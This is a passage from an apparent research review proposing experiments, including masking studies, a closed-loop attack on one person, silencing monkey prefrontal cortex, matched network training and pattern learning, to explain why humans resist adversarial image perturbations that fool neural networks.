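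Veerabadran and colleagues also cite reliance on shape as an important reason some networks' perturbations influence people more. Their explanation concerns which perturbations affect both people and networks, not how large a perturbation either can withstand. An attacker might even be able to fool people more effectively by using a network that relies on the same outlines they do.

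## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The table gives the four explanations' predictions for five experiments. "Limited testing" is the sceptical account.

| Experiment | Visual priors | Recurrence | Early filtering | Limited testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary viewing time, masks and the source of the perturbation | Perturbations from generative and adversarially trained networks work best | Early masks strengthen perturbations from feedforward networks | Enlarging the image strengthens fine perturbations | Some source works even at small budgets |
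| 2. Attack one person in a closed loop | The attack works only by adding recognisable parts of the target | Attacks fitted to masked answers fail on unhurried viewers | The attack shifts into coarse detail | Small changes work, perhaps on that person only |
| 3. Silence feedback in monkeys | Late IT responses get worse if feedback carries the prior | Late IT responses stop recovering | Early IT responses hardly change in the first place | IT and the monkey both make errors, with or without the drug |
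| 4. Train matched networks | Experience or a generative objective helps most | Recurrence helps at equal computation | The front end helps, mainly against attacks that ignore it | Protection fades under adapted attacks |
| 5. Teach a faint predictive pattern, then reverse it | People learn it alone but ignore it beside shape | Reversal misleads hurried answers more | People can't learn it even alone | People learn it, and reversing it fools them |

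The closed-loop attack on a person comes from Guo and colleagues, who call it "an iterative adversarial psychophysics experiment". The other four designs are inferred from the literature and apply published methods to new questions. The sample sizes and worked numbers below are estimates.

### Viewing time, masks and the source of the perturbation

One experiment would start with 400 photographs that show neither of two target categories, such as an omelette when the choices are "cat" and "truck". Researchers would perturb each photograph towards a target using four kinds of network: standard, adversarially trained, recurrent and generative. They would give every perturbation the same ℓ2 length, and repeat the process at lengths of 3, 10 and 20 (about 2, 7 and 13 brightness levels per value on a 224-pixel image). They would keep only the photographs on which each of the four perturbations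 also fools a second network of the same kind as the one that produced it. Otherwise, a weak attack on the recurrent or generative network could be mistaken for human resistance.

Each perturbation needs two controls, a flipped copy and random noise of the same length. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows why length alone is a poor way to match them. Borji studied large changes that leave a network's answer correct but make the object hard for people to recognise. At a length of 16 on small photographs, a second network recognised 49% of the perturbed images, but only about 15% of images with random noise of the same length. Borji's rule that no one sees the same photograph at two strengths is also worth copying.

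People would see the images in three ways:

- for 33 milliseconds, with a mask 17 milliseconds later;
- for 33 milliseconds, with a mask 600 milliseconds later;
- for 800 milliseconds, with no mask.

The two short displays show the same image for the same time, so comparing them isolates the effect of the mask's timing. Changing the display time instead would also alter the brain's initial response. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues found that this response peaked earlier when viewing was shorter, which they interpret as an early disruption of visual activity. The 800-millisecond display also gives the eye more light and more time to move.

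The deciding measurement is how often people choose the attacker's category, compared with both controls. That share should fall as the mask is delayed if recurrence removes the perturbation's influence, but not if extra time only lets evidence build up. Partly hidden objects can be used to check that the masks disrupt recurrence, since *Beyond core object recognition* lists them among the cases that seem to need more than feedforward processing. If early masks don't impair recognition of these objects, the masks probably left the relevant recurrence intact.

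The recurrence account would lose support if early masks made hidden objects harder to recognize but did not make perturbations from feedforward networks more effective on people. Showing people perturbations from recurrent networks would test Elsayed and colleagues' suggestion that people may have their own weaknesses even when they have time to look. The priors account would lose support if perturbations from standard networks affected people as much as those from generative and adversarially trained networks.

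Enlarging the image would test whether people resist perturbations because the eye filters out fine detail. Going from 6 to 12 degrees of view lowers the image's finest stripes from 19 to 9 cycles per degree, which makes them easier to see. If perturbations made against standard networks remain just as ineffective on people, filtering is a poor explanation. Large effects from small perturbations would support the sceptical account, but their absence would do little to refute it, because none of these attacks targets a particular person.

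Detecting a drop from 58% to 55% with 80% power takes about 4,300 choices per condition. Testing four sources under three viewing conditions at one perturbation budget would take about 52,000 choices, or 260 from each of 200 people, before adding controls.

Controversial stimuli made for each pair of network kinds provide a second measure. Each kind should include several networks so that one network's quirks don't determine the result. Reznik and colleagues' gradient-free search would suit recurrent and generative networks. The researchers also repeated 30 trials per session to check whether people gave the same answer twice.

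### A closed-loop attack on one person

Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that a perturbation might exploit the quirks of one person's brain and fool nobody else. He noted that perturbations often transfer between networks trained on the same images but work much less well when the training images differ. No two people have had the same visual experience. He also thought such weaknesses were probably inevitable in any system that generalises from limited examples with an imperfect inductive bias. If he is right, experiments that show the same images to hundreds of people would miss most of each person's vulnerability.

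To look for it, researchers could build a model of one person's answers and improve it daily:

1. Choose 100 features in a late layer of an adversarially trained network. For each new photograph, compute the small change that raises each feature.
2. Add a random mix of these changes to one copy of the photograph and subtract the mix from another. Show the copies one after the other for 100 milliseconds each, at the centre of gaze, and ask which looks more like a bird.
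3. Estimate from the answers how much each feature sways this person towards "bird".
4. The next day, build the mixes from those estimates, keeping some random variation so that the model can still discover its mistakes.

The brief displays also address a problem Kriegeskorte raised, that an attack on individual receptors would require holding the image still on the retina.

A rough calculation gives the number of trials. Suppose the person adds up the features with fixed weights, plus some noise, and a typical random mix leads to the predicted choice with probability p. With k features, the estimated weights have a correlation of about 0.7 with the true ones after

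N ≈ k / (2p − 1)² trials.

| Typical random mix, p | Features | Trials | Predicted choices with estimated weights | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100 | 62,500 | 64% | 69% |
| 55% | 100 | 10,000 | 81% | 90% |

At three seconds per trial, 10,000 trials take about eight hours and 62,500 take 52 hours. Daily refitting should reduce these numbers, because later mixes have stronger effects. Treating all 150,528 pixel values as separate features at p = 52% would take 94 million trials, or about nine years nonstop. The loop therefore has to use a network's features, and it can't find a weakness that those features don't describe.

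For comparison, Guo and colleagues tuned their model of IT on about 20,000 samples after the first day and 100,000 by the last. Each presentation gave spike counts at 21 sites, while a choice between two images gives at most one bit of information. In their online test of whether people could see the perturbations, the median participant completed 1,638 trials, so 10,000 trials is demanding but possible.

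The final test uses new photographs and two people, A and B, each with their own model. Both people see the perturbations made for A and those made for B. If each person is more vulnerable to their own set, the weaknesses are specific to each person, whereas if both sets work equally well on both people, they are shared. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 52% rate takes about 600 choices for each kind of perturbation.

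Other people should also describe the successful images, with no time limit. If they report feathers or a beak, the attack has changed what the picture shows, which fits the priors account. If small changes affect how one person names the image, but everyone else still sees only the original object, that would favour the sceptical account. If successful attacks rely on fine detail as much as on coarse detail, filtering can't be the main protection.

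An attack may fail on a person simply because the model used to design it is poor. To check this, the researchers should run the same loop on a standard network that returns only its choices, with enough noise added to make it as inconsistent as the person. If 10,000 choices are enough to build an attack that fools the network but not one that fools the person, the sceptical account loses support.

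### Silencing a source of feedback

In 2021, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, while recording from IT in monkeys that were telling objects apart. Silencing the region reduced the quality of object information in IT more than 150 milliseconds after an image appeared. The same method could test whether this region helps IT recover from a perturbation.

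The monkeys would identify objects in clean photographs, perturbed photographs and flipped controls, in sessions with the drug and sessions with saline. The team would use Kar and colleagues' challenge images, which are slow to recognise, to check whether the drug works. It would train two linear decoders, each a weighted sum of the sites' activity, to identify objects in clean photographs. One would use spikes from 70 to 110 milliseconds and the other spikes from 150 to 200 milliseconds. The team would then test both decoders on the perturbed photographs.

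Suppose the early decoder is right on 60% of perturbed photographs with or without the drug. The late decoder is right on 80% without the drug and 65% with it. Silencing has then removed 15 of the 20 percentage points of recovery. If it also lowers late accuracy on the flipped controls by 5 points, only 10 of the 15 are specific to the perturbation.

The perturbations have to disturb the early response, or there is nothing to correct. Some of the photographs that seem to disturb it most will have given unusual responses by chance, and chance errors shrink on the next measurement even without any correction. To avoid counting this as recovery, the team should select photographs using half of the presentations and measure recovery on the other half.

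Recording from V4 as well, which feeds into IT, could show where the feedback arrives. *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* reports that when a shape appears, the response of many V4 neurons has two peaks. The second peak comes after the prefrontal response begins and distinguishes partly hidden shapes better than the first. If the same pathway corrects perturbations, V4's second peak should favour the original object, and the drug should weaken that preference.

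If IT recovers just as well with the drug, while recognition of the challenge images gets worse, feedback from the silenced region is not responsible for the recovery. Lateral connections within IT or feedback from other areas could still be responsible. If neither IT nor the monkey recovers even without the drug, recurrence isn't protecting monkeys from these perturbations. Recordings from V1 would test the filtering account, because if a perturbation clearly changes activity there, the eye has not filtered it out. The priors account is hard to test by silencing a region, because that region might supply either extra processing or knowledge of objects.

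### Networks that differ in one respect

Networks allow cleaner comparisons because researchers control everything about them. Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations:

- recurrence or one feedforward pass;
- ordinary photographs or images that follow an infant's visual development;
- training on labels alone or also on generating the image;
- raw pixels or a simulated retina and V1.

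Training each combination from five random starting points gives 80 networks. Each recurrent network needs to be compared with two feedforward networks, one that performs as many operations and one with as many trainable connections, because a single feedforward network usually can't match it on both. All the networks should be about equally accurate on clean photographs.

Each network is then tested with attacks adapted to its design, including any recurrent rounds, random responses, simulated retina or generative search, and with one attack that uses no gradients. An answer counts as robust only if no attack changes it.

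Borji gives an example of why it matters whether an attacker adapts to a defence. One detector measured how far an image's internal features were from normal, and it flagged all the perturbed images. An attacker who took the detector into account evaded it and succeeded just as often. Borji also found that adversarially trained networks still kept their answer after the object had become unrecognisable. Researchers should therefore test for excessive stability as well as excessive sensitivity.

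The networks should also see the exact images that people saw, because people's resistance to transfer attacks is the finding that needs explaining. Wichmann and Geirhos favour comparing errors image by image, a stricter test than comparing overall accuracy. The usual measure, error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

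The recurrence explanation would lose support if recurrent networks were no more robust than either of their feedforward counterparts under the strongest attack. The priors explanation would lose support if neither developmental images nor a generative objective improved robustness or agreement with people. The filtering explanation would lose support if the simulated retina and V1 gave no protection even against attacks designed without taking them into account. A network that withstood every adapted attack as well as people withstand transfer attacks would weaken one reason for the sceptical view by showing that such robustness is possible, although it wouldn't show that people have it.

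Researchers can also swap feedback between images in a network, which they can't do in a brain. While the network processes a picture of a dog, they could replace its feedback with the feedback from a picture of another dog or of a truck. If feedback supplies knowledge about categories, the truck's feedback should do more harm. If it only provides extra processing of the current image, the two replacements should do about equal harm.

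### Teaching people to use a faint pattern

People would learn two categories of unfamiliar objects over five days, with feedback after each of 3,000 trials. Shape predicts the category on 80% of trials, and a faint pattern spread across the whole image predicts it every time. A second group gets the same practice with the pattern, but its shapes predict nothing. Before training, everyone picks which of two images carries the same pattern as a third, and the experimenter raises the contrast until they are right 90% of the time.

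Accuracy in the group without useful shapes measures how well people can learn the pattern. Suppose it reaches 90%. The pattern a person perceives then favours one category by 9 to 1, while shape favours a category by only 4 to 1. When the two conflict, someone with no prior preference for shape should follow the pattern. If people follow shape, they are giving the pattern too little weight, as the priors account predicts. At 70% accuracy, the pattern would favour a category by only about 2.3 to 1, and following shape would be sensible even without a prior preference for it.

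After training, the experimenter reverses the pattern on new images. If the pattern moves each pixel value by 4 levels, reversing it changes the value by 8. If people then switch categories, they have been fooled by a small perturbation whose meaning they learned in the laboratory. That would support the sceptical account, in which resistance depends on which features an attacker uses.

If people learn the patterns easily, filtering can't explain why they ignore them. If people can match the patterns but never learn what the patterns predict, the obstacle is the kind of learning limit that Malhotra and colleagues found with visible features, and the result supports neither filtering nor priors.

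Researchers could repeat Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment on people, using natural photographs. If participants learned to predict the labels for new photographs, they would be using patterns people normally seem to ignore.

### When feedback carries the prior

A mask or drug that removes feedback also removes any knowledge the feedback carries. If people then become more vulnerable, the lost protection could have come from extra processing or from a prior. An experiment that separates the two must change the prior while leaving recurrence intact, then remove recurrence and test whether the changed prior still affects vulnerability.

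Combining the learning experiment with early and late masks would do this. Each person learns two pairs of categories, with a different faint pattern for each pair. At first both patterns are reliable. In the second half of training, one stays reliable and the other becomes random, so the person has reason to distrust it. The number of trials is the same for both, and the patterns swap roles between participants. The test then reverses each pattern. These invented percentages show how often people might follow the reversed pattern:

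| Source of protection | Early mask, trusted | Early mask, distrusted | Late mask, trusted | Late mask, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior in feedforward connections | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Prior carried by feedback | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Recurrence without this prior | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If the prior is stored in feedforward connections, it should protect people even when the mask comes early. If feedback carries the prior, the two patterns should differ in their effects only when the mask comes late. Recurrence that doesn't depend on the prior should protect people equally from both patterns. All three could contribute to the results, but the design can estimate each contribution separately. Filtering can't explain a difference between the patterns' effects, because everyone can see both patterns.

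In human experiments, early masks also reduce the evidence about shape, and people might deliberately ignore the distrusted pattern after seeing it normally. Repeating the training in monkeys and silencing prefrontal cortex with a drug would address both problems. If feedback carries the prior into the visual system, the distrusted pattern should influence late IT responses less than the trusted one does, and the drug should remove that difference. If both patterns influence IT responses equally but the monkeys still ignore the distrusted one, the correction happens after IT. Finding the difference and removing it with the drug would show that a newly learned prior can work through feedback, though a lifetime's knowledge of dogs might still be stored in feedforward connections.

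This combination can't test the sceptical account, because the experimenter chooses the patterns in advance. Testing it requires running the closed loop twice on the same person, once with early masks and once with unlimited viewing time. If attacks fitted to the person's answers under masking fail when viewing time is unlimited, but attacks fitted to their answers under unlimited viewing succeed with the same perturbation budget, then extra time has changed which perturbations work without making the person more robust.
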